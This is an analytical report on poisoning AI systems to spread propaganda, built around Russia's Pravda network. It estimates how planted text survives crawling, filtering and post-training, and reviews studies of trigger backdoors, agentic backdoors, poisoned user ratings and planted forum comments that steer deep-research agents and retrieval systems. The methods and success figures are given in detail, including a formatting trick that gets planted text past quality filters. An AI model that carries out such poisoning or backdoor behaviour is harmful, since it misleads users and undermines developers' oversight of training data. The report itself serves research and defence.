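# Diffuse and targeted influence through AI systems: why poisoning a model's answers does not let an attacker choose who is affected

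## Two ways to influence a decision, and how an AI system's answer is made

Someone who wants to influence a decision can approach the person who will make it or try to change the information that person is likely to see. A lobbyist who wants a minister to drop a tax arranges to brief that minister. A propagandist who wants Western governments to stop arming Ukraine can fill the web with articles and wait for chatbots to repeat them to whoever asks. The lobbyist knows who heard the message, but the propagandist usually doesn't and may never learn whether it reached anyone with a decision to make.

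Influence is targeted when the influencer chooses whose beliefs or decisions to try to change, and diffuse when the attempt affects whoever happens to encounter the altered material or answer. Some attempts fall in between, such as a billboard opposite the finance ministry, or an article in Latvian, which selects a population of readers but no particular individual.

Poisoning means planting material in what an AI system learns from or looks up, so that its answers change. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, emphasises that poisoning can affect people who never see the planted text, whereas older methods such as fake accounts and propaganda sites work only on people who consume them. This appeals to attackers because a reader who would distrust a Russian website may not distrust a chatbot's summary of it. However,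 the attacker must rely on the AI system to pass on the message, and the system selects from it, shortens it and sometimes contradicts it.

### From the web to an answer

Most chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The text a model learns from before its release is its training data. Developers gather it from across the internet and then, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. Training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The finished model does not look up answers in its training data. An article that appears there once changes the parameters very slightly, although a model can sometimes recite a passage that appears many times. The amount of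 text makes this stage hard to monitor, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes.

Next, post-training turns the raw model, which only continues whatever text it receives, into an assistant that answers questions, declines some of them and hedges on others. This stage trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of data.

Many systems add a third ingredient, retrieval, which means looking up documents, often on the live web, while answering. The system turns the question into a search, picks some of the results and passes extracts to the model, which writes an answer from those extracts and from what it learned earlier.

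An attacker can try any of these points. Post-training data is the hardest to reach from outside, because tampering with it usually takes access to the people or firms that prepare it. The other two routes need no such access. The attacker publishes web pages and hopes that a crawler, a program that copies pages in bulk, will collect them for training, or that a search will return them when somebody asks a question. One page can do both, but the damage lasts longer if the page is used for training. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that a developer can block an offending site from retrieval. It treats a full and expensive retraining as the only cure for text that has shaped the parameters. That is a little too absolute, because Hershkovitz mentions other repairs, such as "unlearning"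 methods, but calls them immature and costly.

Poisoned models also differ in when the poison takes effect. In one experiment in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers tried to make models favour one side of a comparison between two products or two factual claims. The models favoured the planted side even on questions kept out of the planted text, and they would do so for any user who asked about that comparison. Other attacks wait for a trigger, a feature of the input that switches on behaviour planted in a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a harmless example in which a trigger makes a model writing in English switch to German. A trigger confines the effect to inputs that contain it, so an attacker might be able to use one to aim an attack.

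### The Pravda network

The running example here is a group of websites known as the Pravda network, after the Russian word for "truth". It came to public notice in February 2024 through *Portal Kombat*, a report by VIGINUM, the French government service that watches for foreign digital interference. VIGINUM found at least 193 sites on shared infrastructure. The oldest dated from 2013 and carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. The newest were five "pravda" sites for readers in France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the United States. None produced original content. Software copied posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, apparently ran them through machine translation where needed, and published them around the clock. The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in under three months.

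VIGINUM attributed the operation to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea, and in 2025 the European Union sanctioned both the company and its founder. The sanctions had little effect, and DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found the network still publishing in spring 2026, on more than 150 websites and in more than eighty languages.

The network is usually described as having 150 sites and publishing 3.6 million articles in 2024. Both numbers come from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* gives NewsGuard's breakdown of the sites: around 40 target Ukraine, 70 Europe and 30 the rest of the world, and the remainder are divided by topic. The article figure appears in Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has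 Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). It matches an estimate in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. Its researchers picked ten sites at random, counted 48 hours of output on each in January and February 2025, found an average of 213 articles per site, and scaled this up to 97 sites and a whole year. So 3.6 million is a yearly rate as of early 2025, not a count for 2024. The rate is also rough, because the ten sites ranged from 3 articles (Guinea-Bissau) to 1,112 (the Serbian-language site), and the sample missed the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days.

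For *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst extracted data from the sites themselves and found more than 3.7 million articles by April 2025, on country-specific sites that began in the summer of 2023. *Link by link* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, put the total above 6 million by November 2025, from roughly 90 sites. The site counts disagree partly because several web addresses can lead to one site. The American Sunlight Project, for example, found 97 sites behind 182 addresses.

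Few people visit the network's sites. The five sites in VIGINUM's report averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. A month later, it was publishing about 1,700 articles a day. The median Telegram channel attached to the network had eight subscribers.

The publisher produces more articles in a day than it receives visits in a month, and the American Sunlight Project judged web crawlers to be its most likely audience. Its sites had no search function, their scrolling often failed, and pictures overlapped the text, whereas RT, the Russian state broadcaster, runs sites that people can use comfortably. The researchers coined the term LLM grooming for publishing large amounts of material in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it. DFRLab now considers that purpose almost certain. Sadeghi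 and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, who told a conference of Russian officials in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

This inference is reasonable but circumstantial. Dougan's remark shows an ambition in Moscow but doesn't establish what Tigerweb's operators intended. The American Sunlight Project also cites timing, since the network's first "pravda" site dates from February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but VIGINUM traced the same infrastructure back to 2013. Search-engine optimisation, also cited as evidence of grooming, helps a site reach human searchers just as well. The project itself offers two other motives that could operate alongside grooming: saturating the web so that other publications pick up the material, and exploiting people's tendency to believe what they have seen several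 times. Other publications are plainly picking up the material, whether or not anyone planned it. ISD found 919 outside websites that had linked to Pravda articles within a year, and of the 303 English-language ones it examined, 81 percent treated the articles as credible. The network therefore reaches more people than those who visit its sites.

Another possible motive is funding, since high volume looks good in a budget request. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their funding. Whatever the motive, the network is a useful test case because its text is public, abundant and easy for crawlers to find, even though audits disagree about how much of it chatbots repeat. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found much less than earlier work did, and Bergmanis-Korāts,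 Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, found sharp differences between languages.

### Four factors

Between a planted article and a changed decision, several things have to go right for the attacker. Alyukov and colleagues list some of them: a user must ask a highly specific question, the topic must be one that good sources cover poorly, and the chatbot's safeguards must fail. Their list stops at the answer. A decision also needs a reader who matters and who believes what the chatbot wrote. Written as a product, the chain is:

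effect on a decision = S × Q × A × W

- S, survival, is the probability that the planted material gets through collection, filtering and training, or into the pool of pages that a search can return.
- Q, the question, is the probability that someone whose decision matters asks that system something on which the material bears.
- A, the altered answer, is the probability that the reply then comes out different because of the planted material.
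- W, the weight on advice, is the share of the distance between the reader's first opinion and the advice that the reader then moves.

Q depends on the query distribution, meaning the questions users ask a system and how often they ask each one. Where the system uses retrieval, A covers two steps. Planted material must first reach the system while it is answering a question, which is called exposure, and must then change what the model writes.

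S, Q and A are probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. W is the average fraction of the gap between a reader's opinion and the planted claim that closes when the reader gets the altered answer. The product of all four is the expected share of that gap that the attack closes for a given decision-maker. With invented values of S = 0.5, Q = 0.1, A = 0.2 and W = 0.3, the product is 0.003, or 0.3 percent of the way. For the lobbyist, the first three factors are close to 1, because the minister is in the room, the tax is on the agenda and the words are the lobbyist's own. With the same W, the briefing moves the minister about 30 percent of the way, roughly a hundred times as far. The advantage of the diffuse route is that the same text may reach a million readers at no extra cost.

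The conditions matter because one factor can be high where another is low. When VIGINUM tested the French site in Google, it was missing from the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine" and ranked first only for narrow queries tied to current events. Planted text does best on questions where it has little competition, which tend to be questions few people ask. Multiplying an average Q by an average A, each taken over all topics, would therefore overestimate the attack's effect.

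The weighting of an AI system's responses can mean two different things, and the formula keeps them apart. The system weighs its sources: training gives more influence to some text than to other text, and retrieval ranks some pages above others. The reader weighs the answer. If an adviser puts the chance of a ceasefire at 20 percent, reads a chatbot's estimate of 60 and settles on 30, the adviser has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.25. Hershkovitz draws a similar line between an algorithmic layer, where models absorb and weight information, and an application layer, where their output meets human judgment. The system's weighing goes mostly into A, and the reader's is W. Improving one can worsen the other. A system that usually chooses good sources earns trust, and then a bad source that slips through gets the benefit of it. (Engineers also call a model's parameters its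 "weights", which is a separate usage.)

The attacker controls none of the four factors. Developers pick and filter the data, search companies rank the pages, users decide what to ask, the model and its maker's design shape the reply, and readers decide how much of it to believe. This report examines the claim that the attacker chooses the content and others decide the rest. The strongest form of the claim is that skill and money don't change this, because the attacker can influence each factor only by publishing more or different content, and because the people who decide the rest can change their behaviour without telling anyone. If so, the attacker can neither choose who is affected nor predict what will happen. DFRLab's finding that the success of such efforts varies greatly and "often by chance" offers some support. The websites of one Chinese operation loaded their articles in a way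 that the crawler DFRLab examined could not read, so the archive received empty pages.

But an attacker who can't choose who is affected may still be able to predict roughly how many people will be, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down without choosing which ones. An attacker also has some influence over who is affected, because the language and subject of the content partly determine who will ask about it. The operators of the Pravda network chose a language, a country and a set of Telegram sources for each site, carefully enough that VIGINUM saw a real effort at targeting.

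## From planted text to trained model: what is lost on the way

Survival, the first of the four factors, has several stages when the target is a trained model. The planted text must be on a page that a crawler visits, remain when that page is converted to plain text, pass the developer's filters, and change the model's parameters in a way that post-training doesn't undo.

### Reaching the crawler

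Some opponents of AI openly try to poison training data, which makes them useful to study. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of tools that these opponents run on websites. Some of the tools trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Another, Poison Fountain, serves fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers looked for this output in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many training datasets. They checked eight addresses and found 564 distinct documents from three of them in the crawls of January to June 2026.

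The other five had contributed nothing. One blocked AI crawlers. One assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, so the archive stored them without their content. One returned only notices to slow down, one served ordinary blog posts, and Common Crawl had no record of the last. Even people who want crawlers to take their text often fail to get it collected. The researchers also found a single page of maze text in FineWeb, a training dataset that draws on Common Crawl. That page dates from early 2025 and the 564 documents from 2026, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

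Website owners also determine how much other material surrounds the planted text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media pages in FineWeb. The share of English state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. These figures apply 2025 judgments of who controls each outlet to every year; with the 2022 judgments, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. The jump after mid-2024 came mainly from independent outlets opting out of crawling. Their pages fell several-fold, while the controlled outlets' pages changed far less. A propagandist's share of the material can therefore grow without any new articles. The effect in English is limited, because all state media together supplied only 0.19 percent of pages in 2025.

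### Counting the losses

The fullest estimate of what gets lost comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their attacker owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

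Website owners control the first. The second depends on the crawler and the software that converts web pages to plain text, and the third depends on the developer's filters.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4 percent. Because posting on live sites could have harmed their owners, they used archived copies and replaced existing comments with planted ones that averaged 37.5 words. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Filters for length, repetition and odd symbols then let through 28.8 percent of pages, a test for English let through 40.4 percent of those, and an automatic quality score let through 47.1 percent of the rest. Together, these three steps kept 5.5 percent of pages.

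The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. Out of 100,000 crawled pages, 3,400 accept comments, about 2,440 of those keep the planted comment through extraction, and about 130 reach the training set. Much of the loss has nothing to do with the comment. For example, a page in Portuguese fails the English test regardless of what is posted under it.

A share of 0.13 percent can still be a large number of documents, because the web is so large. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters the researchers used. One Common Crawl release holds roughly 2 billion pages, and 0.13 percent of that is 2.6 million.

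To reach 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to comment on every page that takes comments, around 68 million in one release. Many of those pages require an account. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comment systems, the researchers found that only 84,429, or 23 percent, took comments without one. If that ratio holds generally, an attacker without accounts could reach about 0.03 percent. In the comparison with Wikipedia, a comment of under forty words also counts as a whole document, the same as a full encyclopaedia article. However, 0.13 percent is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067 percent is a share of the finished dataset. The filters throw out most clean pages too, so the planted comments would make up more than 0.13 percent of the finished dataset.

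HalfLife also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected. A real comment would first have to get past spam protection and moderators, and the crawler would have to visit the page while the comment was still there. The estimate covers only one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter quite differently. The estimate is best read as a rough figure for how much gets through the pipeline once a comment is in place.

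### Whether effort helps

The evidence on comments supports the claim that an attacker's skill and money make little difference. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had passed the filters, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. They also looked at advertising, which an attacker could buy to place text on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. The advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, so buying them would not get an attacker's text into the archive.

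Polishing a planted comment does little to help it get through the filters, because they score the whole page and the comment is a small part of it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments.

Someone who controls the whole page is in a much better position. Zhang and colleagues ran the output of the anti-AI tools through the filters of several public datasets and found that a trivial formatting change raised the share of one tool's maze text that survived from 16.4 to 91.9 percent. Human checkers found errors in two thirds of Poison Fountain's code, yet it passed 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for ordinary code from GitHub. These filters measure whether a document looks like good text or code, so fluent false text can pass. Skill therefore does matter for an operator with its own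 sites, such as the Pravda network, although a developer who notices can exclude a whole domain in one step.

### From surviving text to a changed opinion

Text in the training data may still fail to change the model. To measure its effect, Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and added passages favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. These passages made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers then compared the probability a model gave to each of a set of claims kept out of training with the probability it gave to the same claim with the names swapped. A model without a preference would favour the planted brand half the time, and models trained without the planted passages came close to that.

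The table gives the shift towards the planted brand, in percentage points, at the highest dose.

| Model size (parameters) | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the poison worked about equally well at every model size. Afterwards, 40 percent of the shift remained in the smallest model and 14 percent in the largest. The post-training data was an ordinary mixture of chat and safety examples, so the developer in this experiment removed most of the effect without trying to. The remaining shift in the largest model hardly depended on the dose, since a hundredth of the poison left +2.3 points instead of +2.6, though some of this shift may be noise.

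These results are weak evidence that post-training removes planted opinions, because the models are tiny by commercial standards and the experiment covered only three pairs of brands. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on fifty pairs of products and fifty pairs of facts. At a dose of 0.1 percent, the models still consistently favoured the planted side after two rounds of post-training, and the strength of this bias showed no clear relation to model size. The two experiments used different post-training data and different amounts of text, and nobody has yet worked out which difference matters.

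### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

Discussions of propaganda often cite a much more alarming number from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

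Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, HalfLife's losses look manageable. At a success rate of 0.13 percent, getting 250 documents into the training set means trying about 190,000 pages, or some 6,300 if the attacker skips pages that don't take comments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was a partner in the study, argues that attackers mostly struggle to get anything into the training data at all, rather than to reach a particular number of documents. It adds that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

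The number also varies more than the title suggests. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with its size and over the course of training.

A likely reason for the result is that the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so more clean text doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poison. Opinions are different, because a larger dataset contains more articles about Renault and Airbus, which could contradict it. Even so, the amount of poison seems to matter more than its share of the data for opinions too, at least before post-training. In the brand experiment, the 65-million-parameter model at the middle dose and the 709-million-parameter model at the lowest dose were each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the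 poison's share of the data differed tenfold.

The more important difference is who sets off the behaviour. Practically nobody uses a rare trigger phrase by chance, so the attacker has to supply it, either by typing it or by placing it in something the system will read while working for somebody else. Until then, Q, one of the four factors, is close to zero. The attacker therefore needs access to the conversation as well as to the training data, and anyone who can reach a chosen person's conversation is already close to targeted influence. A changed opinion needs no trigger phrase, because ordinary questions bring it out. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that 250 articles could change what a chatbot tells people about Ukraine.

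### Which planted behaviours last

The experiment with 250 documents stopped before post-training, so it can't show whether the gibberish would have reached users. In the same study, further training on clean text slowly weakened the triggered switch from English to German. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether four planted behaviours lasted through post-training, with the poisoned text for each making up 0.1 percent of the training data. Three did: gibberish after a trigger, repeating private instructions after a trigger, and an untriggered preference for one side of a comparison. The gibberish lasted even at 0.001 percent.

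The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, failed because the models never learned to do it coherently. Safety training had little to do with the failure. Simple behaviours seem to need less poison than complicated ones, which is somewhat reassuring, though perhaps not for long. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in models that operate a computer. It survived full post-training more often in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters they tested. At that size, a trigger that occurs naturally in users' work set off the action at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 10.5 percent for a rare trigger that the attacker must supply.

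In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, clean training on human preferences switched off a trigger planted one stage earlier. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, a trigger phrase survived in 6.7 percent of documents, random characters in about 1 percent, and claims that one brand is better than another in 65.3 percent. This kind of rewriting removes most of the strange text that triggers depend on but leaves most of the ordinary prose that propaganda uses.

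Outsiders can sometimes influence post-training too, because some developers train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who abuses this. Adding 1,000 poisoned ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which a 7-billion-parameter model preferred false financial news from 32 to 73 percent. The change would apply to everyone who used the model. But the poisoned ratings made up 9 percent of the feedback, which one person would struggle to achieve on a popular service, and the developer decides which ratings to use.

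### Pravda in Common Crawl

DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's output had grown much faster than that, so the crawler was collecting only some of it. DFRLab suspects that the crawler had begun to rate the domain as more valuable. The network can encourage this, but the crawler's operator makes the decision.

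DFRLab tested whether archived text ends up in models by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could supply the rest. It couldn't properly test Pravda articles because most of them appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But it reproduced nothing from the website of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

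A text's presence in a crawl shows only that a developer could have trained on it, since Meta and others filter and deduplicate what they take. A model that can't recite a text may still have been trained on it and affected by it, because a model can pick up a claim from many articles without memorising any of them. DFRLab acknowledges that presence in a crawl doesn't prove training, yet still writes that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. That claim is too strong, because the 250-document result DFRLab cites in support concerned gibberish after a trigger, and its own test on Doppelgänger found nothing. It is more defensible to say that 40,000 articles could affect answers on narrow subjects about which little else exists, but probably don't affect answers on the war as a whole.

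Better evidence that state propaganda changes models comes from Chinese propaganda that may not have been intended to influence them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared an open training dataset with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the dataset's Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share with matching passages ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of them.

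The researchers then trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on the scripted articles, followed by standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80 percent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's answers. The conditions favoured the propaganda, since the articles came late in training and the model had previously been trained on relatively little Chinese. Still, the shift persisted through post-training in a model ten times the size of the largest in the brand experiment.

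China's Publicity Department could get its text into so many places because it can tell newspapers what to print. The Pravda network has no such power, so it depends on other publishers choosing to copy or cite it.

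## Live retrieval: which pages the system reads and how it weighs them

An article that was never in a model's training data can still change an answer if a search returns it when someone asks a question. Text retrieved this way avoids the filtering and post-training that weaken text planted in training data. It can also affect answers quickly. In early 2026, two companies' AI tools repeated a journalist's invented ranking within a day of its publication. But the system searches again for each question, so a planted page affects an answer only if that search returns it, and it competes with whatever else the search returns that day.

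### From a question to a handful of pages

When someone asks for a good brunch place in Detroit, the system first writes its own searches, whose wording can differ from the user's and from one run to the next. For each search, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages with a snippet of roughly 25 words from each. Some systems use only the snippets. Others fetch the full pages, although sites such as Reddit block simple attempts to do so, and then keep only the passages that fit a length limit or best match the question. The language model writes its answer from these snippets or passages.

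Planted text can drop out at any of these points. The search engine may rank the page too low or take the snippet from another part of the page. The system may cut the planted passage, or the model may read it and leave it out of the answer.

Deep-research agents go through this cycle many times for a single question and combine the results into a long report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports tests at Cornell Tech that found much less protection against poisoning than one would expect. One would expect more because an attacker can't foresee dozens of searches and one planted page should get lost among the others.

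### The Cornell Tech experiment

The researchers started with 16 basic questions, such as how to cancel an internet contract, which antivirus program to use or which cryptocurrency to buy. A language model rephrased each one ten times, for a total of 176 questions in 11 topics. Three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered them using Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

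The researchers' software intercepted search results before they reached the agent, so nothing on the live web changed. Whenever the results included a particular user-written page, such as a Reddit thread, the software added a sentence of about 13 words recommending a product or business that doesn't exist. If the search didn't return that page, the agent saw unaltered results. The researchers then counted the reports that mentioned the invented name.

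No report mentioned the name unless the agent had received the altered page. The overall rate is therefore a simple product:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

Co-STORM received the altered page in 60.6 percent of runs, and 50.6 percent of those runs produced a report with the invented name in it. The name therefore reached the report through that page in about 30.7 percent of all runs (0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307).

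| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The range in the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 percent of reports, covers only exposed runs. Among all runs, the range is 22 to 37 percent. Of the four factors, this experiment measures only A, the altered answer. The researchers put the text in place and asked the questions themselves, so S and Q are fixed at 1.

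STORM mentioned the invented names most often overall, even though it was slightly less likely than Co-STORM to use the planted text once it had received it. STORM searches more widely, so it had more chances to find the planted page. OmniThink retrieves the fewest pages and writes each section of its report from the three passages closest to the subject, so less of the planted text reached its reports.

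Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall rate for every agent, to between 33 and 46 percent. Altering an entire forum raised STORM's rate to 51.4 percent. But OmniThink's rate was 20.0 percent, slightly lower than with a single page, even though its exposure had risen from 57.4 to 86.4 percent.

### Differences between topics

The averages also hide large differences between topics. Once exposed, STORM always recommended the invented roadside-assistance firm and never recommended the invented cryptocurrency. The Cornell Tech researchers suspect that language models treat an unknown coin with more caution than a new breakdown service, which seems ordinary. Most topics had only 11 questions, so the individual percentages are imprecise, but some topics were clearly easier than others.

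None of the agents retrieved the altered page for questions about food supplements for losing weight. Only OmniThink retrieved it for questions about supplements for building muscle, and it never used the planted name. The researchers think other sources, such as health authorities' websites, dominate these searches.

Supplements were more vulnerable than that result suggested. The researchers later ran Co-STORM on 460 questions about supplements that have little authoritative evidence behind them and that official sources hardly cover. The questions were adapted from posts in online communities. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs (21.5 percent), and 46 reports (10 percent) recommended a compound that doesn't exist. To predict the effect of planted text, one has to know both the topic and the questions people ask about it.

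### Two commercial products

The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial agents because these search on the companies' own servers. Testing them would have meant publishing false recommendations on the live web, which the researchers considered unethical. Instead, they put the same 176 questions to two commercial products and counted the citations. User-written pages made up 623 of the 5,157 citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research (12.1 percent) and 3 of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research (0.4 percent). For the open agents, the share was between 17 and 19 percent.

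Citations don't show everything a system has read, so the true exposure could be higher in both products. But the same Reddit comment would have a fair chance of reaching a Gemini report and apparently very little chance of reaching an OpenAI report. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's search, its choice of sources or its citation policy explains the difference, or how long it will last. The researchers easily manipulated the three open agents, but they didn't attack ChatGPT or Google's products. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* nevertheless presented the research as a finding about the tools behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

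### Why the attacker need not guess the question

The Cornell Tech results are the best evidence against the claim that attackers have little control over what happens to their text. The attacker in that experiment didn't need to know the user's wording, the agent's searches or the model that wrote the report, whereas the work of Alyukov and colleagues and of VIGINUM suggested that planted text appears only in answers to very specific questions. The agents keep returning to the same few pages however people phrase a question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube page for all eleven wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. For each agent, at least ten of the eleven topics had a user-written page that came up for two or more wordings. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 of these pages in common, so a single comment could have reached both.

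The planted text doesn't have to be prominent either. When the agents read entire Reddit threads instead of snippets, the planted passages made up less than 4 percent of what they received, but 30 to 53 percent of the exposed reports still mentioned the invented name. Filters for strange text would make matters worse, because the planted sentences were more fluent than the genuine posts around them. Comparing finished reports didn't reveal the poisoning, because a poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

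*MIRAGE* (Chen, He et al., 2026) also describes an attack that works without knowing users' questions in advance, although it assumes that the planted document is already in the system's collection. For a commercial topic that people discuss on forums, an attacker may therefore be able to influence a sizeable share of all answers with very little text. Where the attacker places that text makes a large difference, so skill matters more here than it did in getting comments into training data.

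The attacker still can't control whether the system retrieves the page. The researchers had two advantages. They could see which pages each agent had already retrieved for the same questions, while the user of a commercial product sees only the citations. They also added their sentence directly to the snippet, whereas a real search engine picks which words of a page to show. The runs with entire threads don't depend on the second advantage, and their overall rates were 18 to 31 percent, even with three altered pages.

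A real comment would also have to stay online. The Cornell Tech researchers did not test how long planted posts survive moderation or how search results shift over time. If moderators removed half of the comments before any agent searched for them, Co-STORM's 30.7 percent would fall to about 15. Moderators can also ban a whole topic. 404 Media reported that the forum r/biohackers banned all discussion of peptides because companies had flooded it with promotional posts. Developers can block user-written sites too. When the researchers blocked eight of these sites in Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that this score is a crude measure and that blocking also removes useful advice from real people, but a developer under pressure might well accept the loss.

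The attacker also can't choose who asks the question. The experiment had no users, only questions the researchers selected because forums discuss them and manipulating the answers could be profitable. An invented restaurant in Detroit would reach both tourists and locals, and whoever planted it couldn't direct it to a particular food critic or find out whether the critic had seen it.

### When planted text sits beside the right answer

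After retrieving planted text, the model still has to weigh it against everything else it retrieved. Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website "almost the same." If nothing else affected that weighing, planted text would be about as effective against good evidence as it is in a list of restaurants.

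An experiment on British building regulations suggests that it does considerably worse. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a 2026 master's thesis by Yingyan He, used LightRAG, an open-source system that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents. The collection held two official volumes of guidance, and the 150 test questions asked for things like the minimum width of an escape stair. For each question, the attacker added one, three or five passages that gave a wrong answer. The attacker knew the exact questions in advance, unlike anyone attacking a public chatbot.

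With one planted passage per question, the system cited it every time but gave the planted answer instead of the correct one in only 16.0 percent of cases for one half of the questions and 10.7 percent for the other. With five planted passages, the rates rose to 21.8 and 26.7 percent. The additional passages didn't push out the correct evidence, as the number of genuine references per answer also grew, from about 3.5 to 7, while the planted share of references rose from about 22 to 42 percent.

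The attack was much better at removing the right answer than at replacing it with the wrong one. With five passages, the correct value was missing from 60 to 62 percent of answers, and more than half of those gave neither value or declined to answer. The attack didn't cause every failure, since the system scored only 84 to 90 percent on the clean documents. This is a poor result for an attacker who wants engineers to believe a particular number, but it might satisfy one who only wants to create confusion. The system's tone hardly changed, whichever mistake it made. Under attack, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, while the share of firmly worded answers fell by 4.3 points.

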